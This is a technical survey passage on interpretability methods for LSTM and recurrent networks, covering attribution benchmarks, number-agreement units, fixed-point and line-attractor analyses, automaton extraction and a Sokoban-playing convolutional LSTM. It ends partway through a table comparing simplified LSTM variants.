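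Deleting words avoids the need for human labels. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence from the input to a sentiment LSTM, starting with the highest-scoring word, and measured how far accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and deletion guided by occlusion, using changes in class probability, scored 100. LRP with the signal-takes-all rule scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. When they instead started from misclassified sentences and deleted the words that counted most against the true class, LRP scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient times input 31.

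Gradient times input passed the subtraction test but did poorly on the deletion test, while contextual decomposition failed at subtraction and did well on deletion. Arras and colleagues note that deletion tests favour occlusion, which is itself a deletion method. Poerner and colleagues add that deletion leaves broken sentences unlike those in the training data. Such unfamiliar inputs were also the suspected cause of occlusion's trouble with subtraction.

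*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of standard to current language models. Removing high-scoring sources should make the model's text less probable. The paper also checks whether the summed scores of several sources predict the effect of removing them together. Interactions between sources make this effect hard to predict for any method that gives each token one score.

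### What small networks can show

A method that fails on an LSTM with one memory entry isn't reliable for LSTMs in general. A method that succeeds on it may still fail on a larger network, which may compute in different ways. A failure on the small network also doesn't show how often the method goes wrong in practice, because a hand-built automaton sends everything through the hidden state, while a sentiment classifier may keep most of its evidence in the cell state. Hao points out that users can't tell whether a method suits a trained network without knowing what the network computes.

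Before blaming the coupling for a method's failure, we would want to see the method succeed on a network that computes the same function by the direct route. Hao's counter and automaton networks come closest to providing this test. Integrated gradients did nearly as well as possible on the counter network and about as well as chance on the automaton. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the automaton's units are also heavily saturated, and the counter network still needs the hidden state to recognise completed pairs. The subtraction result is weaker evidence, because addition is a different function as well as one that doesn't need the coupling. Two methods handled subtraction without trouble, so not every method fails when a network depends on the coupling.

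Some of the inconsistency between tests would remain without any recurrence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how well they identify the important components of transformers, which have no recurrence. On verb agreement, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, about the same as integrated gradients. On each of four kinds of arithmetic, it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

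## What gates, cells and word interactions do in trained networks

The tests on small networks show that an LSTM can send its answer through the hidden state, but not how much LSTMs trained on ordinary text rely on this. Some studies of LSTM language models only recorded the values of cells and gates as the network processed text. Such recordings can show that a cell's value rises inside quotations, but not whether the predictions depend on that cell. Other studies intervened, for example by fixing a unit at zero, and measured how the predictions changed. A unit here is one entry of the cell state, together with its gates, candidate and hidden-state entry.

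### Readable cells and saturated gates

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict text one character at a time, using *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured passages of text according to the value of a single cell at each character. One cell's value started high on each line and declined until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotations or comments, and the value of one rose with the code's indentation. The error signal in training reached back at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages first and then also work on longer ones.

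They present these cells as examples, and they didn't remove any of them to see what the network would lose. Their evidence that the network uses long-range information comes from its predictions. In the Linux code, the LSTM gave closing braces a higher probability than a model limited to the last 20 characters did. The advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, increased until the distance reached about 60 characters, and then slowly shrank.

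A readable cell can still leave the coupling unexplained. Suppose a text uses the same character to open and close a quotation, and a cell has the value $a$ outside quotations and $b$ inside them. If the gates and the candidate depended only on the current character, a quotation mark would always turn the old value $c$ into $fc + w$, with the same $f$ and $w$ each time. The cell would then need

$$fa + w = b \qquad fb + w = a$$

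Subtracting one equation from the other gives $f = -1$, but a forget gate can't be negative. So if the other characters don't change the cell's value, the network must use the hidden state to treat the second mark differently from the first. In an upper layer, the input from the layer below could also supply this information. The label "quotation cell" describes what the cell's value tracks, but not how the network distinguishes an opening mark from a closing one.

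Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the upper layers, most gates were saturated much of the time. Some forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so their cells kept nearly all their stored content while adding more. No forget gate was almost always shut, and no output gate was consistently open or consistently shut. In all their models, the first layer's gates mostly took intermediate values, which Karpathy and colleagues could not explain.

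A gate at 0.9 responds to small changes in the hidden state only about a third as strongly as a gate at 0.5. If a forget gate is always open, the hidden state can affect that cell's memory only through the input gate and the candidate. A gate that is sometimes open and sometimes shut responds strongly to the current character or the hidden state, but the share of time it spends at each extreme doesn't show which. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes saturation figures like these as "not easy to interpret", though they may indicate whether a cell acts mainly as a memory.

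### Two units that carry grammatical number

The most detailed account of a mechanism in a trained LSTM concerns subject-verb agreement. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an existing network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They gave it sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". Then they repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units fixed at zero in turn.

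Only two units, when ablated, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hardest sentences, where a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects, and unit 776 only for plural ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 600 sentences in each row.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without singular unit | Without plural unit |
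|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | drop under 10 | drop under 10 |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | drop under 10 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | drop under 10 | 48.0 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | drop under 10 | 78.3 |

When the verb came right after the subject, removing a single unit made little difference. Ten other units also encode grammatical number, but they switch to the number of the latest noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did. The network thus has a simple method for short distances and a more specialised one for long distances.

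Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates of the two number units. When a singular subject arrives, the singular unit's forget gate clears the old value and its input gate lets in a new, negative one. Until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate is mostly near 0, so "cars" doesn't overwrite the value stored at "boy". The output gate opens just before the verb, when the network needs the number to predict the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The input gate isn't fully shut at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues tentatively attribute this to compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

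One cell therefore carries the subject's number along the direct route. But something has to keep the gates in position while the network reads "near the cars". To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still open at each word. Among the units with the largest weights in this regression was unit 1150, whose value rises between the subject and its verb and drops right afterwards. It follows this pattern even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two.

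Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong recurrent weights into the gates of both number units. Compared with all the other weights into those gates, its weights into the forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and those into the input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. Inside the plural unit's forget gate, the relevant term of the sum is

$$V^{f}_{776,1150}\; h_{t-1,1150}$$

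While unit 1150 is positive, this term pushes the forget gate towards 1, and the matching term pushes the input gate towards 0. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, both effects reverse and the number unit can take in new information. So in this network, which was trained on ordinary text, one unit stores the number and another controls that unit's gates through the hidden state.

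The evidence that unit 1150 controls the gates of the number units is weaker than the evidence that those units store number. Lakretz and colleagues removed unit 1150 together with the other units that encode sentence structure, and accuracy fell on sentences with an intervening noun. The drop was clearly larger than with random groups of units when the subject was singular and the noun plural ($p < 0.001$), but the difference was borderline in the reverse case ($p = 0.052$). Removing units also removes everything else they do, so the drop may not come from the number units' gates. A sharper test would zero only the weights from unit 1150 to those gates. Lakretz and colleagues instead inferred the control from the size of the weights and the timing of the activity.

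Even if the inference is right, it explains the gates of two units by the value of a third, which has its own gates. It is still unknown how the network recognises that the main verb has arrived, rather than the verb of a relative clause. Fan's objection to saying that gates decide what to keep also applies here, although this account traces the cause one step further back. The other units that encode structure had no easily interpretable behaviour and no clear connection to the number units.

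An attribution could miss how the words between the subject and the verb affect whether this circuit keeps the plural. In the plural unit's unrolled sum, "boys" gets nearly all the credit for the stored value and "near the car" gets almost none, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know where the plural came from. But "near the car" also helps determine the value of unit 1150, and if those words ended the dependency early, the network could lose the plural before the verb.

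### A default number and gender

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined the same network with a modified contextual decomposition. The original method assigns every interaction between a chosen phrase and other tokens to the rest of the sentence. The researchers object that this discards relevant information in cases such as agreement, where the subject determines the verb's form but the words in between determine when that information should be used. They therefore assign content from the phrase to the phrase even when other tokens set the gate that scales it. When the phrase sets a gate that scales other tokens' content, they still assign the result to the rest of the sentence.

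With this change, the phrase in the earlier example with ten forget gates of 0.95 keeps the full 60 per cent of what it added to the cell, instead of about 4 per cent. The new division follows the signal-takes-all rule of Arras and colleagues and, like that rule, misses words that act only through gates.

Jumelet and colleagues then asked which verb form the network would prefer if only one part of the final hidden state counted. The third column shows the results for the part that comes from the subject, and the fourth for the part that comes from the biases in the gates and the candidate and from the initial states. All figures are percentages of correct verb forms.

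| Sentences | Whole network | Subject's part | Biases' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject next to verb | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| Plural subject next to verb | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

The biases strongly favour singular verbs whatever the subject is, while plural verbs need evidence from the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is the network's default. Verb frequency doesn't explain this, since the plural verbs in the test were over five times as frequent in the training data as the singular ones. The output layer's own biases favour the plural. Without them, the subject's contribution gives the correct verb for 91.3 per cent of the singular sentences in the first row, instead of 73.3 per cent.

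A default can't fully explain how the network handles singular subjects. When Lakretz and colleagues removed the singular unit, accuracy fell to 54.2 per cent on sentences with a plural noun between subject and verb, whereas a default independent of the sentence should have survived. The biases' contribution does depend on the sentence, because the words set the gates that scale it, so some of the supposed default may pass through the singular unit.

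Jumelet and colleagues found a similar pattern with pronouns by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" after sentence openings like "The father likes the woman, because". The network always gave "he" the higher probability when both people were men, but did so in only 1.2 per cent of cases when both were women. When both people had jobs stereotypically associated with women, "he" was more probable in 84.6 per cent of cases. The contribution of the bias terms alone favoured "he" in every sentence. In this case the default is also the more frequent word, as "he" occurs nearly four times as often as "she" in the training data. Their experiments on a second language model gave similar results.

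Part of the reason for a prediction may therefore not lie in any token. If the network predicts "greets" partly because its biases favour the singular, an attribution method that divides the whole prediction among the words will credit them with the biases' contribution.

Jumelet and colleagues call the link between plural subjects and plural verbs causal, but their method doesn't intervene in the network. It selects part of a finished computation, with the gates kept at their values for the full sentence. The figures also depend on how the method divides each gate's value. When they left out all joint effects with the biases, the subject's part was right for 69.7 per cent of singular subjects next to the verb. When they always added the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues do, the figure was 7.7 per cent. Both versions point to a singular default, but they differ greatly in how much a singular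 subject contributes without the biases.

### How far pairs of words depend on each other

The agreement circuit involves one grammatical task. To find out how strongly words interact in general, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, by Saphra and Lopez, turns contextual decomposition into a measure for any pair of words. Write $h_A$ for the part of the hidden state that the method assigns to word $A$, $h_B$ for the part it assigns to $B$, and $h_{AB}$ for the part it assigns to both together. The decompositional interdependence of the two words is

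$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{AB} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{AB}\rVert}$$

The measure is zero if the two contributions simply add up. For the final memory in the two-token example, it is $0.608 / 0.817 = 0.74$, so the interaction is about three quarters as large as the joint contribution.

Saphra and Lopez trained an LSTM with one layer of 400 units on Wikipedia text and applied the measure to English sentences with annotated grammar. Interdependence was higher between words that were close together than between words far apart. Among pairs the same distance apart, it tended to fall as the number of grammatical links between the two words rose, most clearly for words further apart in the sentence. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is one link from "questions" and two from "asked". The pattern held for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for function words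 such as determiners and prepositions.

If this is typical, explaining an LSTM may be easier than the number of possible routes suggests, because the strong interactions are mostly between words that belong together grammatically. An explanation could then score phrases rather than single words. But the measure doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, since forget gates would make words interact even without the coupling. It also depends on which joint effects contextual decomposition assigns to a phrase. Saphra and Lopez report that the two parts of the decomposition add up to the original output with an error below one part in 100,000, but acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the method divides the credit correctly.

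Their second set of experiments tracked how interdependence changed during training. The training data were a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. In a thousand places, an opening symbol preceded a phrase of fixed length and then a closing symbol, much as "either" leads to "or". In one version of the data, these phrases also appeared frequently elsewhere, so the network could memorise them. In the other, they appeared only between the two symbols.

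Networks trained with familiar phrases learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but they could do so only after those phrases and failed when random tokens filled the gap in the test. Networks trained with unfamiliar phrases could predict the closing symbol mostly from the opening symbol's own contribution. The opening symbol and the phrase were much more interdependent in the networks trained with familiar phrases, and this interdependence kept rising during training.

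The networks had the same architecture and the same rule to learn, yet some kept the tokens' contributions fairly separate and others entangled them. So the LSTM equations permit strong interactions, but the training data help determine whether a network develops them. Saphra and Lopez caution that natural language is predictable in ways other than through memorised phrases, so the result may not carry over to it.

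### How long a word's influence lasts

Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, in *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, measured how much a small change in one word's embedding changes the cell state several words later. For a delay of $\tau$ words, they averaged the matrix of derivatives over all positions in a text and split it into separate directions:

$$G_\tau = \text{average of } \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_{t-\tau}} = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

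This is a singular value decomposition. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the space of embeddings, and the matching entry of $\Sigma$, its singular value, measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the memory. A direction might correspond to a property of words such as number or gender, but the method doesn't need a list of these properties in advance. Verwimp and colleagues first rescaled the embeddings so that all directions varied equally. Otherwise, a property whose values are far apart in the embeddings would appear to have little influence.

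The study's main network had one layer of 256 units and was trained on 900,000 words of newspaper text. A word's influence fell quickly as more words followed, but more slowly than the exponential fall seen in an LSTM with random weights. Some influence remained after more than 40 words, whereas in a simple recurrent network it had practically vanished after 20. Nearly all of the influence that remained after 40 words lay in about five directions, so only a few of a word's properties still affect the memory by then.

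Rare words had more influence than common ones, and their influence lasted longer. The largest singular value at the word itself was at least 3 for 99 per cent of the words that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, and below 1 for 75 per cent of those that occurred 500 times or more. Verwimp and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the decay for individual words, and estimated that the influence of "the" has a half-life of about one word and that of "congressional" about six. Nouns and verbs had the largest influence, while determiners, prepositions and conjunctions had the smallest.

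A word can have low influence by this measure even if the network hasn't forgotten it. Saturation can hide the word's influence, as in other gradient methods, and so can averaging, because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. A function word could matter a great deal in particular sentences by changing a gate and still have a small average.

The derivatives add up both routes, but a test on artificial data gives a hint about the hidden-state route. Verwimp and colleagues trained an LSTM with 50 units on sequences made of a single token, 15 copies of another token, a new single token, and 15 copies of the first token. The network has to retain the first token throughout the intervening run, and it learned to do this almost perfectly. The first token's influence on the cell state fell, then rose again as the network got closer to having to predict it.

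Influence can't grow along the direct route, so the rise suggests that the hidden-state route was involved. For example, the hidden state may have fed the token's identity back into the candidate, which wrote it to memory again. But the rise could also have occurred because derivatives that cancelled in the average at short delays cancelled less at longer ones.

For ordinary text, the size of the hidden-state route's effect seems to depend on how it is measured. Small changes tend to make it look weak, because most gates in the upper layers are often saturated. Yet the gates of the number units move between nearly open and nearly shut within a single sentence, and the network gets the verb wrong far more often if the stored number is lost. To measure the route directly, one could replace an early word and run the network twice, once normally and once with all later gates and candidates held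 at their original values. In the second run the change could travel only by the direct route, so the difference between the two runs would be the effect of the hidden-state route.

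## Explaining the movement of the whole state

The coupling makes it hard to separate one token's influence from another's, but we can still describe how the network behaves as a whole. At each step, an LSTM combines its current state with a token to get a new state. Write $s_t$ for the state, which in an LSTM is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$, and $F$ for all six equations together:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

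In the film-review network, the 168 memory entries and 168 hidden-state entries together form a point in a space of 336 dimensions, and reading a review moves that point along a path. Researchers who take this view study where the state tends to settle and which differences between states last.

One reason to study the whole state is that information may not stay in one unit. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units to remember some facts and report them after a delay. They found that under unfavourable conditions the information could move from unit to unit during the delay. A correct label for a single unit could therefore be wrong at the next step.

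### Fixed points and linearisation

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For a particular input $x^*$, it satisfies

$$s^* = F(s^*, x^*)$$

Suppose a neutral token always sets the forget gate of a one-entry LSTM to 0.9 and adds 0.05 to its memory. A memory of 0.5 then becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5$, so 0.5 is a fixed point. A memory of 1.0 becomes 0.95, then 0.905, and keeps approaching 0.5. Because nearby states move towards it, 0.5 is a stable fixed point, also called an attractor. Near an unstable fixed point, small differences grow. With many dimensions, a fixed point can be stable in some directions and unstable in others, and is then called a saddle.

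Linearisation replaces the network's equations near a fixed point with a linear approximation. Take the fixed point for a zero input, and let $\delta$ be the distance of the state from it. Then

$$\delta_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\delta_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ holds the new state's derivatives with respect to the token. In an LSTM, $J_{\text{rec}}$ includes both the direct route and the hidden-state route.

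Some directions in the state space are simple to follow because $J_{\text{rec}}$ only multiplies them by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Over $k$ steps, a difference in such a direction is multiplied by $\lambda^k$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, almost nothing is left after ten steps, but if it is 0.999, the difference lasts for hundreds of steps. The time constant $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ is the number of tokens after which about 37 per cent of a fading difference remains.

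To find fixed points in a trained network, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, minimise a measure of how fast the state moves. For a network that advances in steps, it is

$$q(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(s, x^*) - s \rVert^2$$

which is zero only at a fixed point. They start the search from many states that the network visits during its task, then linearise around each point they find. Running the network until it settles would find only the attractors, but minimising $q$ also finds saddles. It finds slow points too, where the state still moves a little. Linearisation can work there if the drift is small compared with the linear term.

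Sussillo and Barak demonstrated this on a network of 1,000 units with three independent on-off memories. A pulse on one input sets the matching memory to +1 or −1 and should leave the other two unchanged. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three memories. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually strengthened a pulse from 0 to 1, the state came closer and closer to a saddle, which marked the boundary between two memory states, and then crossed to the next attractor.

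These were simple recurrent networks without gates. The search is still used. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies it to networks whose units change at different speeds and which also have no LSTM gates.

### A line that stores the evidence

In a line attractor, the fixed points form a line. A state pushed off the line returns to it, but a state pushed along the line stays where it lands, so its position can store a number. A one-entry LSTM can store a number like this in two ways. If the forget gate is 1 and nothing new enters, every memory value is a fixed point. If the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate, which depends on the hidden state, can restore the lost tenth of the old value, approximately and over a limited range. The eigenvalue is 1 in both cases, so finding a line attractor doesn't show whether the direct route through the forget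 gate or the coupling through the hidden state preserves the memory.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for such structures in LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler network with one gate, and ungated recurrent networks. They trained all four types to classify reviews as positive or negative, and used an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as their main example.

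Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in that LSTM's states over 1,000 test reviews, whereas the states had spread over many more directions before training. The search for fixed points found about 500, which lay close to a line aligned with the weights that produce the final classification. Without input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. Positive words pushed it towards one end of the line and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

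Around these fixed points, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a difference along the slowest direction keeps about 84 per cent of its size, and a difference along either of the next two keeps about 17 per cent. Only a few directions can therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end.

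The linear approximation also gives an account of each token. Its effect $k$ steps later is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t\big)$$

Here $r_a$ is a direction that $J_{\text{rec}}$ only scales, and the number in brackets is how strongly the token pushes the state in that direction. Along the line, the scaling factor $\lambda$ is close to 1, so a word has nearly the same effect wherever it occurs. These effects add up as in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

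The approximation is good for one step but poor for a whole review. The predicted next state was typically off by about 10 per cent of the size of the true one. This error is hard to interpret, since a single word may move the state by less than that. The errors accumulated over many steps, and a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore say that a single linear system can't replace the LSTM in practice.

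Sentiment classification is also an easy case for this kind of explanation, because it depends little on interactions between words. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM was 95.1 per cent accurate and a bag-of-words model 93.4 per cent. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks. The line attractor explains the part of the networks' behaviour that resembles counting words, but their use of context needs another explanation.

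The line generalises to more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier work on text classification in which the attractors for $N$ classes form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

### How "not" changes the next words

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review. This lowered the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, by about 4 per cent, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model. The GRU therefore used word order, which counting along a line can't explain.

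Their explanation starts from $J_{\text{inp}}$, which measures how the state responds to the next token. In an LSTM, the memory part of this matrix is the earlier matrix $M_t$ with the input weights $W$ in place of the recurrent weights $V$. It has a term for each of the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, and an earlier "not" can change all three through the hidden state. If the gates and the candidate depended only on the current token, the input gate and candidate terms would be the same whatever word came before. The change in $J_{\text{inp}}$ after a word measures how that word alters the state's response to the next one.

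Maheswaranathan and Sussillo set the GRU's state to a point on the line, gave it one of the 10,000 most common words and measured this change. The change was small for most words but large for some, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". These modifier words push the state off the line into a region where the network responds differently to the words that follow. After "extremely", positive words count as more positive and negative words as more negative. After "not", positive words count for less and negative words push the prediction upwards.

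The state then returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance among the states that followed modifier words. A push along the first direction decayed with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens, and a push along the second with an average of 4.3 tokens, so after ten tokens about 2 per cent of the first push and 10 per cent of the second remain.

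To test whether the GRU depends on these states, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the words were shuffled, while removing random directions had almost no effect. On test phrases, the network still counted positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". This is strong evidence that the GRU depends on these states to handle modifiers, because the intervention separates the two parts of the mechanism.

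They then added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. In the extended model, each of 400 modifier words changes the weights of the words after it, and the change fades exponentially. The model also emphasizes words near the beginning and end of a review, as the GRU does. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| Bag of words with modifiers, beginning and end | 95.63 | 90.75 |
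| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the extended model recovers about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage over the plain bag of words and does better than the LSTM. So a short description can capture most of what the coupling contributes to this task. But two models with similar accuracy may still classify individual reviews differently, or make the same decisions for different reasons.

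The figures for directions and time constants and the results of the removal experiment come from the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated several of the other analyses on an LSTM and found very similar patterns. The simple recurrent network had no clear modifier directions and hardly responded to modifiers. They suspect this is because it was hard to train, since an ungated network could in theory use the same mechanism.

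The measurements of modifier words start from states on the line, but in "not very good" the state is already off the line when the model reads "very". The approximation for one modifier then no longer directly gives the effect of the next. One could linearise again at each new state, but that would produce a separate explanation for each sentence instead of a single mechanism for many inputs.

### Extracting a finite automaton

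When the states form separate groups instead of a line, the network works like the finite automaton in one of Hao's hand-built networks. A table that gives the next state for each combination of state and token can describe the network's behaviour. The network with three on-off memories approximates an automaton with eight states.

One can extract an automaton from a recurrent network by running the network on many strings, grouping similar states and recording which group each token leads to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996). They see a parallel in recent research that looks for circuits inside large language models.

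For example, a one-entry LSTM can determine whether a string has an odd number of a's. A start marker sets the memory to 1. At each b, the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays shut, so the memory doesn't change. At each a, the forget gate shuts, the input gate opens and the candidate is $\tanh(-5h_{t-1})$. If the output gate is open, a memory of 1 gives a hidden state of 0.76 and a candidate of −0.999, which becomes the new memory. The next a changes the memory to 0.999. The states form two groups, which give the following table.

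| Current state | After an a | After a b |
|---|---|---|
| Even (memory near 1) | odd | even |
| Odd (memory near −1) | even | odd |

The automaton explains the answer for any string, even though the network depends on the coupling at every a. Scores for individual tokens are much less useful here, because a reader couldn't use them to work out the answer for another string. The unrolled sum credits only the last a, because the forget gate at that step erased everything before it. Leave-one-out gives every a an equally large effect, because deleting any one of them reverses the answer.

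The table is only as accurate as the grouping. A real forget gate never reaches 1. If the gate's value is 0.99 at each b, 500 b's in a row shrink a memory of 1 to less than 0.01, which is close to the border between the two groups. An automaton extracted from short strings can therefore be wrong about long ones.

### Discrete states without separate fixed points

A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the symbols it produces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) gave simple recurrent networks of 50 to 200 units random noise as input and trained them to produce sequences with the same statistics as such a model. The trained networks did not use the solution one might expect, a separate attractor for each hidden state. The networks had no gates, so the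 results are not about LSTMs.

The state of a trained network always settled at a single fixed point without noise, but moved around closed loops with it. On these loops, the state stayed longer in slow regions, each associated with a different output, and crossed quickly between them. A small set of units, which Torre and colleagues call "kick neurons", triggered the crossing at the edge of a slow region. Interventions on these units confirmed their role.

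Linearising around the one fixed point gave little insight into this behaviour. Torre and colleagues instead started many short runs from each part of the state space and measured how long the most probable output stayed the same. It stayed the same for more than 8 steps on average in the slow regions, and for 2 to 8 in the zones that triggered a crossing. An LSTM that reads text also receives a new input at every step, so its fixed points for a zero input may likewise leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

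### A convolutional LSTM that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game by trial and error (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network has 1.29 million parameters and trained for about two billion moves (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

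The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole grid, forms a channel, so the hidden states have 96 channels in total. A convolution computes the gates for each square from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold the planned paths of the boxes and the player. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. When they cleared these channels' memory from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while clearing 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

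The network builds a plan through its recurrent weights, which extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls add negative values, which spread back along the path and weaken it, so that another path can replace it. The network had trained on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. This supports their explanation well beyond the training levels.

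They also tested each part of the LSTM by replacing it with its average value in the first of the three runs before every move.

| Part replaced by its average | Fall in performance (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66 |
| Cell state | 21.28 |
| Input gate, candidate, output gate or hidden state (each alone) | 100 |

The plan therefore passes from one move to the next mainly through the hidden state and its recurrent weights. In the agreement network of Lakretz and colleagues, by contrast, a cell stored the subject's number by keeping its forget gate open. So an LSTM can rely heavily on the coupling and still have a mechanism people can understand. The test doesn't show that the forget gate is useless, because a constant average can still preserve memory, and the gate helps a few channels select the next move. The output gate also differs from the standard one in using tanh, so it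 can be negative and reverse the sign of what it scales.

The hidden state of one channel can control the input gate of another. Suppose two boxes will cross the same square, the first moving right and the second later moving down. The network stores the later move in a long-term channel. While the first move is pending, the hidden state of the "right" channel keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel low. Once the first box has moved, this inhibition ends and the plan to move down enters the short-term channel.

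Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an analysis of the weights applies to all inputs, unlike explanations of language models that hold only for one prompt. But to explain the network's plan in a given level, they had to follow the activations in that level. In one 20 by 20 level, a path traced back from the target ran into a wall, and the network switched to another. When they forced the values near that wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it.

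## What is lost when gates stop reading the hidden state

Replacing the hidden state of the Sokoban network with an average destroyed its performance. But a trained network may fail without a connection it relies on even if the task doesn't require that connection, because a network trained without it might have learned another method. To measure what the coupling between the gates and the hidden state contributes, researchers have to train a new network without it.

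### Taking the LSTM apart

Levy and colleagues regard an LSTM as a combination of two recurrent networks, a simple recurrent network that computes the candidates and a memory cell that adds them up with weights from the gates. They trained LSTMs with parts missing to see which of the two matters more.

The first simplified LSTM removes the hidden state from the candidate, which becomes $W_g x_t$, without tanh or a bias. A word's candidate is then the same in every sentence. The second model also removes the output gate, so $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$. The third combines the simple candidate with gates that depend only on the current token, such as $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + b_f)$, so neither the candidate nor the gates depend on the previous hidden state. This model apparently keeps the output gate. The last model has no gates or memory cell and is just the simple recurrent network.

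The table gives perplexity for two sizes of language model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. A perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better. The other columns, where higher is better, show the overlap with the right answer for two question-answering systems (BiDAF and DrQA), the percentage of words that a parser attached correctly in the sentence's grammatical structure, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

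| Model | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, large | BiDAF | DrQA | Parsing | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
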